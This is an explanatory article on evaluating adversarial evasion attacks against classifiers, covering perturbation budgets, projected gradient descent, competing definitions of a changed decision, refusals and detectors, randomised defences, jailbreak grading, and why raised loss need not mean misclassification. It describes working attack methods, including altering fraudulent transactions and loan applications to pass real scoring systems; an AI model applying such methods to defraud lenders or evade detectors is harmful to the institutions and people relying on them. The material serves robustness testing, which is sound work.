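# When an adversarial attack counts as successful: changed decisions, raised loss and valid inputs

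## Classifiers, losses and perturbation budgets

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make the classifier mislabel it. A classifier is any model that has learned from examples to sort inputs into labels, such as a spam filter, a face-recognition system or a model used for loan decisions. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. It traces the idea back to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to find such inputs for neural networks by following the model's gradients. Researchers now use these attacks as tests, so they need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded.

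At Sony, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud-detection system in daily use. The system gives every transaction a risk score. It gave 35 of the 44 a lower score than the original, but it marked only 6 as safe and accepted them without a human check. At least 29 of the altered frauds therefore got a lower score but the same result as before. The attack succeeded on those 29 if a lower score is enough, but not if the decision has to change.

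The same experiment gives a success rate of 80% if we count lowered scores and 13.6% if we count accepted frauds. Only the second rate matters to a fraudster, but published work uses more than one definition of success. To see why these definitions can give different results, it helps to know what a classifier computes before it reaches a decision.

### From scores to a decision

A neural-network classifier usually ends by computing one raw number for each label. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and a larger one means more support for its label. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into numbers that look like probabilities:

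pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (People treat these as probabilities, but nothing in the formula guarantees that a label with 0.67 is right two times in three.)

A classifier's decision is its final output. In the usual set-up, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) adopt in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, this is the label with the highest score. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so comparing logits gives the same decision as comparing probabilities. The margin is the largest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true one. If the true label is the one with logit 2 in the example above, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. The margin is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest score.

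Fraud and loan systems mostly compute one risk score and compare it with a threshold. The threshold is often far below one half, because bad cases are rare in the training data and so the model's scores run low. Cartella and colleagues built a loan classifier on a public set of 1,000 German credit applications and tuned its threshold to 0.192, so that any application scoring above it is rejected. One rejected application had a score of 0.275. The attack changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the score to 0.127 and turned the rejection into an acceptance.

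Under the highest-score rule, 0.275 would have counted as an acceptance from the start, because the "good risk" label would have scored 0.725. Cartella and colleagues ran three attacks from a standard software toolbox that assumes a threshold of 0.5, and none found a successful alteration. When they gave the attacks the real threshold, all three succeeded on every application.

Neither the margin nor the threshold is what most attacks work on. They work on a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less support to the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true label y:

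L = −ln p_y

Cross-entropy is 0 when the true label has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to 0. For the loan application above, whose true label is "bad risk", the attack raised the cross-entropy from 1.29 to 2.06. If the attack had stopped at a score of 0.20, the loss would already have risen to 1.61, but the applicant would still have been rejected. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss over many examples, while an attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

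An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. With a thousand labels, the choice of target changes the result a good deal, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target for each input and the hardest. With two labels, each input has only one possible wrong label, but the direction of the error still matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who defend against malware may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

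### Measuring the size of a change

Without some limit on the attacker, the whole exercise is trivial. Anyone can get a picture of a cat labelled "dog" by swapping in a picture of a dog. Tests therefore usually set a norm budget, written ε, on the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the clean input and the candidate that the attack returns. Three measures of size are common:

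- L0 counts how many of the input's numbers changed at all.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.

Suppose the clean input is three numbers, (0.40, 0.70, 0.20). Here are three ways to perturb it.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
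| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 3 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0, 0.10) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Of the three perturbations (0.03, 0, −0.04), (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) and (0, 0, 0.10), an L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows the first two, and an L2 budget of 0.06 allows only the first. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the third, which exceeds both of the other limits. So "a small perturbation" has no definite meaning until the tester names the measure as well as the number.

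The right measure depends on the data. Most of the early work was on images, where researchers hope people won't notice a change with a small norm. Carlini and Wagner use all three measures and say that none matches human perception perfectly. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest that L0 may be more natural than L-infinity. This makes sense because a yes-or-no feature can't change by a small amount such as 0.05.

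The size of a perturbation budget also depends on how the data are scaled. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked models that predict which Lending Club borrowers will default, under an L-infinity budget of 0.1. They had rescaled every continuous field to run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 means a tenth of that field's range. Annual incomes in the raw data run from zero to about $8.7 million, with a median of $64,000, so a tenth of the range is about $870,000. The researchers removed some extreme values before rescaling, so the actual allowance may well be far smaller, but readers can't convert 0.1 to dollars without knowing the cutoff.

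### The attack problem and its usual substitute

With a budget in place, the attacker's task has an exact form. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set it beside the task that attacks mostly solve instead. Write x for a clean input that the classifier gets right, y for its true label, x′ for the candidate, and C(x′) for the decision on the candidate. The attacker wants to

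**find** x′ such that C(x′) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ in D.

D is the set of inputs that the classifier accepts at all, for instance images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. What attacks usually do is

**maximise** L(x′, y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ in D.

Both problems have the same limits, but one asks for a changed label and the other for as much loss as possible. The second replaces the first because a decision stays constant over wide stretches of inputs and then jumps, which gives a search no slope to follow, whereas a loss changes a little with every small step. A smooth quantity that replaces the decision in this way is called a surrogate loss. Cross-entropy is the common choice, and the margin can also be used. A targeted attack has the same structure, with the aim C(x′) = t for a chosen label t, and the usual substitute is to minimise the loss measured against t.

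Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, which gives a distance for each input. Carlini and colleagues list the average of those distances and the average worst-case loss within a budget among the accepted ways to measure robustness. These two averages are different quantities, and neither is the share of inputs on which the decision changes.

The best-known method for the maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. (The name comes from general optimisation, where the aim is usually to go down. Here the method climbs.) It goes like this:

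1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each number in the input whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Move every number a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the result has left the budget, project it back, meaning replace it with the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity budget this just means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Clip to the legal range D as well.
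3. Repeat from the new point, for a fixed number of steps.

As one line, with P for the projection:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

Suppose the input is again (0.40, 0.70, 0.20), with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, and the loss rises when the first and last numbers go up and the middle one goes down. The first step gives (0.42, 0.68, 0.22) and the second gives (0.44, 0.66, 0.24). The third would reach (0.46, 0.64, 0.26), which is 0.06 away from the start, so the projection moves it back to (0.45, 0.65, 0.25). If the gradient keeps its signs, the attack stays there. In a neural network the signs can change between steps, so many small steps tend to find more adversarial examples than one big step.

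The starting point also matters. Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point inside the budget, and they can rerun it from other random points and keep the best result. They tested increasingly thorough attacks on a network they had trained to resist attack, using images of handwritten digits and the same L-infinity budget of 0.3 each time. The network classified 98.8% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under a single large gradient step, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps of 0.01, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

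All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which takes full access to the model (a white-box attack). For attackers who can only send queries, NIST's classification has two categories. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores or logits, often to estimate the gradient, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. Attackers can also build the altered inputs on a substitute model and hope they work on the target, as the Sony team did against the live fraud system.

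The Lending Club study also used PGD. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran it for 40 steps of 0.01 with "fully paid" as the target label, and let it alter only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income. Against a logistic regression, 40 steps are unnecessary because the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so PGD and a single step of 0.1 end up at the same point. The attack reduced the number of loans the model marked as likely defaults from about 17,232 to 15,947 of some 62,600, a drop of about 7%. Every loan the attack altered could have moved toward "fully paid", but the drop reflects only those that crossed the decision boundary.

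### Three separate questions

Judging a candidate comes down to three questions, and each of them needs its own check:

1. Is the candidate within the stated norm budget?
2. Is it valid, meaning an input that the test may count?
3. Did the classifier's decision change in the way the test specifies?

A successful attack must meet all three conditions. The 29 frauds that got lower scores but were still blocked don't count, however far their scores fell, because the decision didn't change. Carlini and colleagues observe that the size of the change may hardly matter in malware detection, because the altered program only has to evade the detector and still do its damage. In that setting, the validity rule largely takes the place of the norm budget used for images.

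Results can also leave open whether the altered inputs are valid. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers attacks on classifiers of network traffic, and compares each attack with random noise of the same size. On one dataset, with an L-infinity budget of 0.50, the attack got past an XGBoost model in 64.7% of cases, compared with 26.1% for the noise. That is good evidence of changed decisions within a stated budget. But the attack could alter every feature in a standardised version of the data, and the paper warns that some of its successes may not correspond to traffic that could exist on a real network.

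## What counts as a changed decision

Researchers have checked whether an attack changed the decision by comparing the classifier's output on the candidate with one of three things: its output on the clean input, the true label of the clean input, or the true label of the candidate. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature this way and names each one.

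Write C(x) for the decision on the clean input x and C(x′) for the decision on the candidate x′. Write y(x) and y(x′) for the labels that are actually correct for each of them. A candidate within the budget then succeeds under

- prediction change, if C(x′) ≠ C(x);
- corrupted instance, if C(x′) ≠ y(x);
- error region, if C(x′) ≠ y(x′).

The name "corrupted instance" treats the candidate as a damaged copy of the clean input, so the classifier's job is still to recover the original's label. The error region is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and an attack succeeds in that sense if it pushes an input into the set. (Learning theorists also call the error-region version "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", the ball being everything within the budget.)

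The definitions differ in the true labels they need. A tester can measure prediction change without true labels, by running the classifier on the clean and perturbed inputs. Corrupted instance needs one true label per clean input, which any labelled test set has. Error region needs a true label for each new input the attack creates.

### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a filter labels messages "spam" or "ordinary", and someone edits a message that really is spam. The filter may have been right or wrong about the original, the edited message may still be spam or may now be harmless, and the filter may give it either label, so there are eight possible cases.

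| What happens | Output before → after | True label after the edit | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit has no effect | spam → spam | spam | no | no | no |
| The edit fools the filter | spam → ordinary | spam | yes | yes | yes |
| The filter was wrong and stays wrong | ordinary → ordinary | spam | no | yes | yes |
| The edit corrects the filter's mistake | ordinary → spam | spam | yes | no | no |
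| The message stops being spam and the filter follows | spam → ordinary | ordinary | yes | yes | no |
| The message stops being spam and the filter keeps its old label | spam → spam | ordinary | no | no | yes |
| The filter was wrong, and the edit makes its answer right | ordinary → ordinary | ordinary | no | yes | no |
| The filter was wrong, and the edit flips both the truth and the output | ordinary → spam | ordinary | yes | no | yes |

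The definitions agree only in the top two cases.

If the filter was already letting the spam through, the attacker succeeds under both the corrupted instance and error region definitions, even with a perturbation of zero. This is fine for measuring how often the filter is wrong under attack, but misleading for measuring the attack itself, because it counts mistakes the filter makes without the attack. Many tests therefore attack only inputs that the classifier gets right, which also changes the denominator of the success rate.

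Prediction change has the reverse problem, since it counts a corrected mistake as a successful attack. The Lending Club study's drop in loans marked as likely defaults counts changed outputs. Some of the borrowers whose loans were no longer marked that way may have gone on to repay, in which case the altered application corrected the model's mistake. Prediction change can also make a useless model look good, since a network that always gives the same wrong answer passes the test perfectly, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*.

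The corrupted-instance test gives the wrong result when an edit changes the true label and the model correctly changes its output to match. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Each input is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, so flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label. A perfect classifier changes its output too, so under the corrupted-instance test an attacker who can flip one bit succeeds on every input, while under the error-region test no attacker can succeed. Once the attacker's budget is large enough to reach every possible input, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can pass the corrupted-instance test.

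A model that keeps its answer when the correct answer changes can look much more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues showed this on a toy problem where they knew the true rule. Each input was a string of 100 random bits, and the true label was "yes" if every bit in a certain subset was 1. The learning algorithm started from the strictest possible rule, "yes" only if all 100 bits are 1, and loosened it whenever a "yes" example in the training data contradicted it. With a subset of 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is a "yes", and there were 7,232 training examples. So the algorithm almost always kept its starting rule, which is almost never wrong on random strings because the right answer is nearly always "no".

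A random string has about 50 zeros, so an attacker has to flip about 50 bits before the learned rule outputs "yes". This is the average distance under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But only about 10 of the zeros are in the subset that determines the true answer. Flipping those 10 makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no", so the average distance to an actual mistake is about 10 bits. The two definitions that are easy to measure overstate this classifier's robustness by a factor of five.

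### When they agree, and what testers can measure

Two conditions remove the disagreement. If the classifier was right about the clean input, then C(x) = y(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the perturbation leaves the true label alone, then y(x′) = y(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. When both conditions hold, all three definitions coincide. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, expect this in natural settings such as image classification, where the altered picture still looks like the original to a person. (Whether a norm budget can guarantee that is another matter.)

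Evaluations mostly use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the model's output on the altered input with y, the label that came with the clean input. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a paper on how researchers compare attacks, defines the attack success rate as the share of inputs for which an attack within the norm limit causes an output other than y. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise requires the highest-scoring label on the altered input to differ from y.

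Formal definitions don't always match this practice. The survey *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) defines an adversarial example by the altered input's own true label, as in the error-region test. It applies the same standard to targeted attacks, so a model that outputs the attacker's chosen label has made no error if that label is now correct for the altered input. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer the error-region definition, because a perfect classifier should have zero risk.

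Testers can rarely check a model's decisions on altered inputs against the true labels. Wang and colleagues call this "typically not measurable" because altered inputs usually have no labels. For pictures, the obstacle is mostly expense, since people could label each candidate. For loans, the labels may not exist. The true label records whether a real borrower repaid, and nobody lent money to the altered version of that borrower. Diochnos and colleagues could make this check on their bit strings only because they had written the true rule themselves.

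For most tests, it makes sense to attack inputs that the classifier gets right, compare the new output with the clean input's label, and use a validity rule to check that the true label hasn't changed. Without that check, a tester can't be sure that a changed decision is a mistake.

### The decision belongs to the deployed system

In all three formulas C is the decision of the system that people actually use, including whatever it does to the model's scores. Suppose a lender rejects any application whose risk score s is above a threshold τ. An attack turns a rejection into an acceptance exactly when

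s(x′) ≤ τ < s(x).

The attack that lowered the German loan application's score from 0.275 to 0.127 succeeds at any threshold from 0.127 up to just under 0.275, including the 0.192 that the Sony team used. A lender with a threshold of 0.10 would have rejected both versions, and one with a threshold of 0.30 would have accepted both, so the same attack on the same model would have failed in either case. A success rate measured at one threshold therefore doesn't carry over to another.

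A system can also have more than two possible actions. It might block payments that score above 0.7, send those between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer, and let the rest through. An attack that moves a payment from 0.8 to 0.5 has changed the system's action, but the payment still hasn't gone through. Evaluators therefore have to state in advance which changes count.

Some classifiers output a short list, such as the five most likely labels. The corrupted-instance test then naturally becomes whether the true label has dropped off the list. Say a picture of a cat scores 0.50 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.40 and 0.45. The top label is now wrong, but "cat" is still second, so the attack fails against a system that outputs five labels. An attack succeeds against a list of k labels only if at least k wrong labels outscore the true one. Prediction change is harder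 to define for lists, because the same five labels could come back in a different order, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as a change.

### Refusals and detectors

Some classifiers can decline to answer, an output usually written ⊥. Whether the attacker wins by causing a refusal is a choice that can completely reverse a result. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, set out the two usual rules:

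- If refusals are errors, the system fails on an input when some x′ within the budget gives C(x′) ≠ y.
- If refusals are allowed, it fails when C(x) ≠ y, or when some x′ within the budget gives an output that is neither y nor ⊥.

Refusing a clean input is an error under both rules. Chen and colleagues apply them to a classifier of handwritten digits that declines to answer when its confidence is low. With refusals of perturbed inputs allowed, its robust accuracy was 75.50% under an L-infinity budget of 0.4. But for 99.30% of the test images, a perturbation of 0.02 or less could make it refuse. If those refusals count as errors, its robust accuracy is at most 0.70%, even with a budget of only 0.02.

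The right rule depends on what happens after a refusal. A fraudster gains nothing if the system hands the payment to an investigator. But a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly marked speed-limit sign may need a person to step in, and an attacker who wants to stop the car has succeeded. Chen and colleagues propose a rule in between, on the grounds that a classifier should handle tiny changes but might reasonably refuse inputs with large ones. The tester picks a fraction α between 0 and 1, and a refusal is an error only if the perturbation is no larger than αε. Setting α to 1 gives the strict rule, and setting it to 0 gives the lenient one.

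If refusing to classify an attacked input doesn't count as an error, a classifier can get a perfect score on attacked inputs by never answering. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes such a classifier, which has 0% error on attacked inputs and 100% error on ordinary ones. A tester who allows refusals has to report the error on both kinds of input.

A detector placed in front of a classifier works in much the same way. If the detector flags the input, the system outputs ⊥; otherwise it outputs the classifier's label. The tester has to run each candidate through both parts, because an input that fools the classifier but is flagged by the detector is not a successful attack on the system. Error and accuracy also no longer add up to 100%. If the system labels 50 of 100 candidates correctly, flags 30 and mislabels the other 20, accuracy is 50% but error, as *GAT* (2019) defines it, is 20%.

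The right rule can even differ within one study. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and can abstain if no label wins clearly. When the study measures how large a change the classifier is guaranteed to withstand, it reports abstentions, since hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When it tests how well the method blocks privacy attacks, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail "simply because the model refuses to answer".

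### Models that answer at random

Some defences add fresh random noise every time they classify an input, so the same candidate can get different labels on different tries. There is then no single decision C(x′), only a probability p that the output is right. If the attacker can send the same candidate N times and needs just one mistake, the classifier has to be right every time. With independent noise, the chance of that is

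p^N.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If a classifier that draws new noise each time has a 0.9 chance of being right on each try, it is right on all ten of ten tries only 35% of the time, and on all fifty of fifty tries about 0.5% of the time. A version that picks its noise once and keeps it has the same average accuracy on a first try, but its answer to a given input never changes, so asking again doesn't help the attacker.

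The average of p over all inputs isn't enough to work out how often the classifier withstands repeated tries. If it is always right on half of the inputs and right 80% of the time on the other half, the average is again 0.9, but it gets all ten tries right on about 55% of inputs, compared with 35% if p were 0.9 on every input. A tester therefore needs the probability for each input separately, or has to repeat the queries. Lucas and colleagues ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from a standard set of small photographs, and used the results to simulate repeated attempts against smoothed classifiers that vote over different numbers of copies. The randomised version was less robust than the fixed-noise version in every case, including the vote of 100 copies that the original defence used.

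Randomness also breaks the prediction-change test, because the output can change even when the input doesn't. If a model picks one of two labels with probability 0.9, two runs on the same clean input disagree 18% of the time. So the tester should send the clean input as many times as the candidate and report how often each gets a wrong answer. The candidate should also succeed under random choices that the attacker didn't use to build it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

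Models that write text have this randomness too, and they don't output a label, so a grader has to decide whether each answer is a success for the attacker. The grader is often another model, and its mistakes change the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a share α of the answers are true successes, and the grader accepts a fraction TPR of those and a fraction FPR of the failures, the expected success rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). With α at 0.5, a grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.60 and one with rates of 0.76 and 0.16 gives 0.46, although both grade 80% of the answers correctly. Graders in real use can be much worse. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and agreed about 1,437 of them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking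 Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack by checking that answers contained no stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% by having a model grade them against written criteria. When they looked at 50 of the answers, 31 just repeated the request in English. They also sent 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each without altering them, and the success rate was 100% by the phrase check and 50% by the written criteria. An attack that gets 100 tries per request therefore has to exceed those rates to show that it has any effect.

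## Why a higher loss does not establish a misclassification

Most attacks search for a higher loss, so a higher loss is usually the first thing an attacker has to show. It is tempting to argue from there to a misclassification:

1. The attack raised the loss on this input.
2. A high loss means that the classifier is wrong.
3. So the attack made the classifier wrong.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes it as widely accepted that "the higher the loss, the higher the attack success rate". Attacks often do raise the loss, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can check this. But a rise doesn't establish that the loss is high enough for a misclassification. If the cross-entropy loss goes from 0.01 to 0.6, the correct label still has a probability of about 0.55, so a classifier that outputs its highest-scoring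 label is certain to be right.

Step 2 is also false over a wide range of losses, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true label, while the decision depends on how that probability compares with those of the other labels. Even when the loss is high and the classifier is wrong, the attack may not have caused the error, because the classifier may have been wrong before the attack.

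### What the loss settles when there are K labels

Suppose a classifier outputs the most probable of K labels. If p is the probability it assigns to the true label, the cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p.

If the loss L is below ln 2, the classifier is right, because the probability p it gives the true label is above 1/2. The wrong labels share less than 1/2, so none of them can have a higher probability than the true label. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives this proof in an appendix.

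**If L is above ln K, the classifier is wrong.** The true label's probability p is then below 1/K, so the K − 1 wrong labels have a total probability above (K − 1)/K. Their average is therefore above 1/K, and at least one of them must be more probable than the true label.

**If L is between ln 2 and ln K, the classifier can be right or wrong.** Here p is between 1/K and 1/2. If the rest of the probability is spread evenly, each wrong label gets (1 − p)/(K − 1), which is less than p, so the classifier is right. But the rest adds up to 1 − p, which is more than p. If one wrong label gets a large enough share of it, that label's probability exceeds p and the classifier is wrong.

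Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, reach the same two numbers from the other direction. They show that ln 2 is the lowest loss a wrong answer can approach and ln K is the highest loss a right answer can approach. (They count a tie for first place as an error. Ties are the only complication at the two end points.)

| Number of labels | Right if the loss is below | Wrong if the loss is above | True-label probabilities that leave it open |
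|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | none, apart from a tie at 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 4.605 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

Adding labels raises the highest loss a correct classification can have, but not the lowest loss a misclassification can have. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use this to construct a correct output with a higher loss than an incorrect one. With 1,000 labels, their method gives outputs like these two. In the first, the true label has probability 0.0015, one wrong label has 0.0005 and each of the others has 0.001, so the classifier is right with a loss of 6.50. In the second, the true label has 0.4995 and a single wrong label has 0.5005, so the classifier is wrong with a loss of 0.694. An attacker who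 could reach either output and chose the one with the higher loss would choose the first, where the attack fails.

### Two candidates from one photograph

Trained networks produce such pairs too. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, publish the full outputs for two candidates made from the same photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, so each colour value could move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The photograph's true label is number 4.

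| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 4 (true) | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of label 6 | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| The other eight labels together | 49.50% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Network's output | label 4 | label 6 |

Candidate A has a higher loss than candidate B because the network gives its true label only 30% probability. The network still labels A correctly, because the other 70% is spread over nine labels and none gets more than 20%. In B the true label gets slightly more probability, but most of the rest goes to label 6, so the network misclassifies it.

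The true label's logit is 1.438 in candidate A and 2.864 in candidate B, so an attacker who judged progress by how far that logit had fallen would also have preferred A, the failed attack. B succeeds because label 6 has a logit of 3.367, higher than the true label's. In A, label 6's logit is only 1.036, so the true label still ranks above it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a high loss is not sufficient for a misclassification. That is true of losses between 0.693 and 2.303, like these two. With ten labels, a loss above 2.303 does guarantee a misclassification, because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth and the most probable label always has at least one tenth.

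One photograph shows that the loss can rank two candidates wrongly, but not how often it does. Bui and colleagues searched for single perturbations that would fool four networks of different designs at once, and tracked each network's loss and error rate during the attack. Within one network, a higher loss went with a higher success rate, but they found no clear relation between networks when they used cross-entropy. A likely reason is that networks differ in how they spread probability over the wrong labels, so one network can be right and another wrong at the same loss. The loss is therefore a fair sign of progress against a single network, but a poor way to tell which of two networks an attack has fooled more often.

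### The highest loss in the budget can belong to a right answer

It might seem that these cases come from attacks that stopped too early, and that a thorough search for the highest loss would end in a misclassification if one existed. Robey and colleagues give a small example where it doesn't. The input is two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the classifier computes three logits:

−x₂ for label 1, −x₁ for label 2, x₁ for label 3.

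The clean input (0, −1) gives logits of 1, 0 and 0. The model correctly outputs label 1, with a loss of 0.551. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.8.

To raise the cross-entropy as far as possible, the attacker has to divide the budget between x₁ and x₂. Raising x₂ lowers the true label's logit. Moving x₁ away from 0 raises one wrong label's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, which adds only a little to the loss. Using the whole budget on x₂ gives the candidate (0, −0.2), with logits of 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss rises to 0.970, the highest value within the budget, but the classifier still outputs label 1.

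If the attacker divides the budget equally between the two numbers, the candidate is about (0.57, −0.43). The logits are then 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the model predicts label 3. The loss is 0.920, lower than before. This misclassification is within the budget, but an attacker who found the exact maximum of the loss would have missed it.

### Two labels, and thresholds other than one half

With two labels, ln 2 and ln K are equal, so there is no uncertain range between them. If the classifier outputs whichever label has more than half of the probability, the decision changes at a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A rise in loss still doesn't prove that the decision changed, as three examples show.

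| True label's probability | Loss | Size of the rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.55 | 0.010 → 0.598 | about sixtyfold | right before and after |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.654 → 0.734 | 12% | right, then wrong |
| 0.45 → 0.01 | 0.799 → 4.605 | nearly sixfold | wrong before and after |

The attack with the smallest rise in loss, in both percentage and absolute terms, is the only one that changed the decision. The decision changes when the loss crosses 0.693, so an input that starts just below that level needs only a small increase.

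The loss level above which an input is misclassified depends on the system's decision threshold. Suppose a lender rejects an application when its risk score s, the model's probability for "bad risk", is above τ. The lender can wrongly accept a bad risk or wrongly reject a good one, and each mistake has its own loss level.

- If the applicant really is a bad risk, the true label's probability is s. The lender wrongly accepts when s ≤ τ, which means L ≥ −ln τ.
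- If the applicant really is a good risk, the true label's probability is 1 − s. The lender wrongly rejects when s > τ, which means L > −ln(1 − τ).

| Threshold τ | Lender accepts a bad risk at a loss of at least | Lender rejects a good risk at a loss above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.192 | 1.650 | 0.213 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.051 |

The 0.192 row is the Sony team's German loan classifier. Their attack got a bad-risk application accepted by raising its loss from 1.29 to 2.06, which crossed 1.650. But the loss was already far above 0.693 before the attack, when the system correctly rejected the application. The same system would wrongly reject a good applicant with a score of 0.25, whose loss would be only 0.288. Comparing the losses of 1.29 and 0.288 with 0.693 would therefore give the wrong answer about whether each decision was correct.

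With two labels, a tester who knows the true label and the threshold can work out the decision from the loss, but reading the decision directly is easier and safer.

If a system outputs a list of the k most likely labels, a loss below ln(k + 1) guarantees that the true label is on the list. If the true label had probability p and were off the list, k + 1 labels would each have probability at least p, which is impossible when p is above 1/(k + 1). For a list of five, the threshold is 1.792. When the list has two or more places, no loss is high enough to guarantee that the true label is off it. For example, one wrong label can take 99.98% of the probability and leave the true label second with 0.01%, which gives a loss of 9.2.

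### Average loss over many inputs

Test results usually cover many inputs, and a tester may report the average loss over all of them, which can also mislead. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels with a threshold of one half, and initially gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on each of ten inputs. The mean loss is 0.010.

One attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.55 on all ten inputs. The mean loss is now 0.598, but the classifier makes no mistakes. Another attack lowers that probability to 0.45 on two inputs and leaves it at 0.99 on the other eight. The mean loss is 0.168, and the classifier makes two mistakes. Even if an attack lowered the probability to 0.45 on seven of the ten inputs, the mean loss would be 0.562, still below that of the attack that caused no mistakes.

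A classifier that is right on every input can have a higher mean loss than one that is wrong on almost all of them. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 on each of 100 inputs. It classifies them all correctly, with a mean loss of 0.691. Suppose another gives the correct class a probability of 0.4999 on 99 of those inputs and nearly 1 on the last. It misclassifies 99 inputs, but its mean loss is 0.686.

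Le and colleagues prove that every smooth loss has this problem. The average loss ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as their error rates, on every possible dataset, only if the loss has one fixed value for all correct answers on a given label and a higher fixed value for all wrong ones. The gap between the two values must also be the same for every label. Such a loss just counts errors and adds a constant. As in the ten-input example, their proof relies on the fact that if some correct answers have a lower loss than others, a classifier can make a few mistakes and offset them with many low-loss correct answers. They also show that the result holds when an attacker can move the inputs within a budget.

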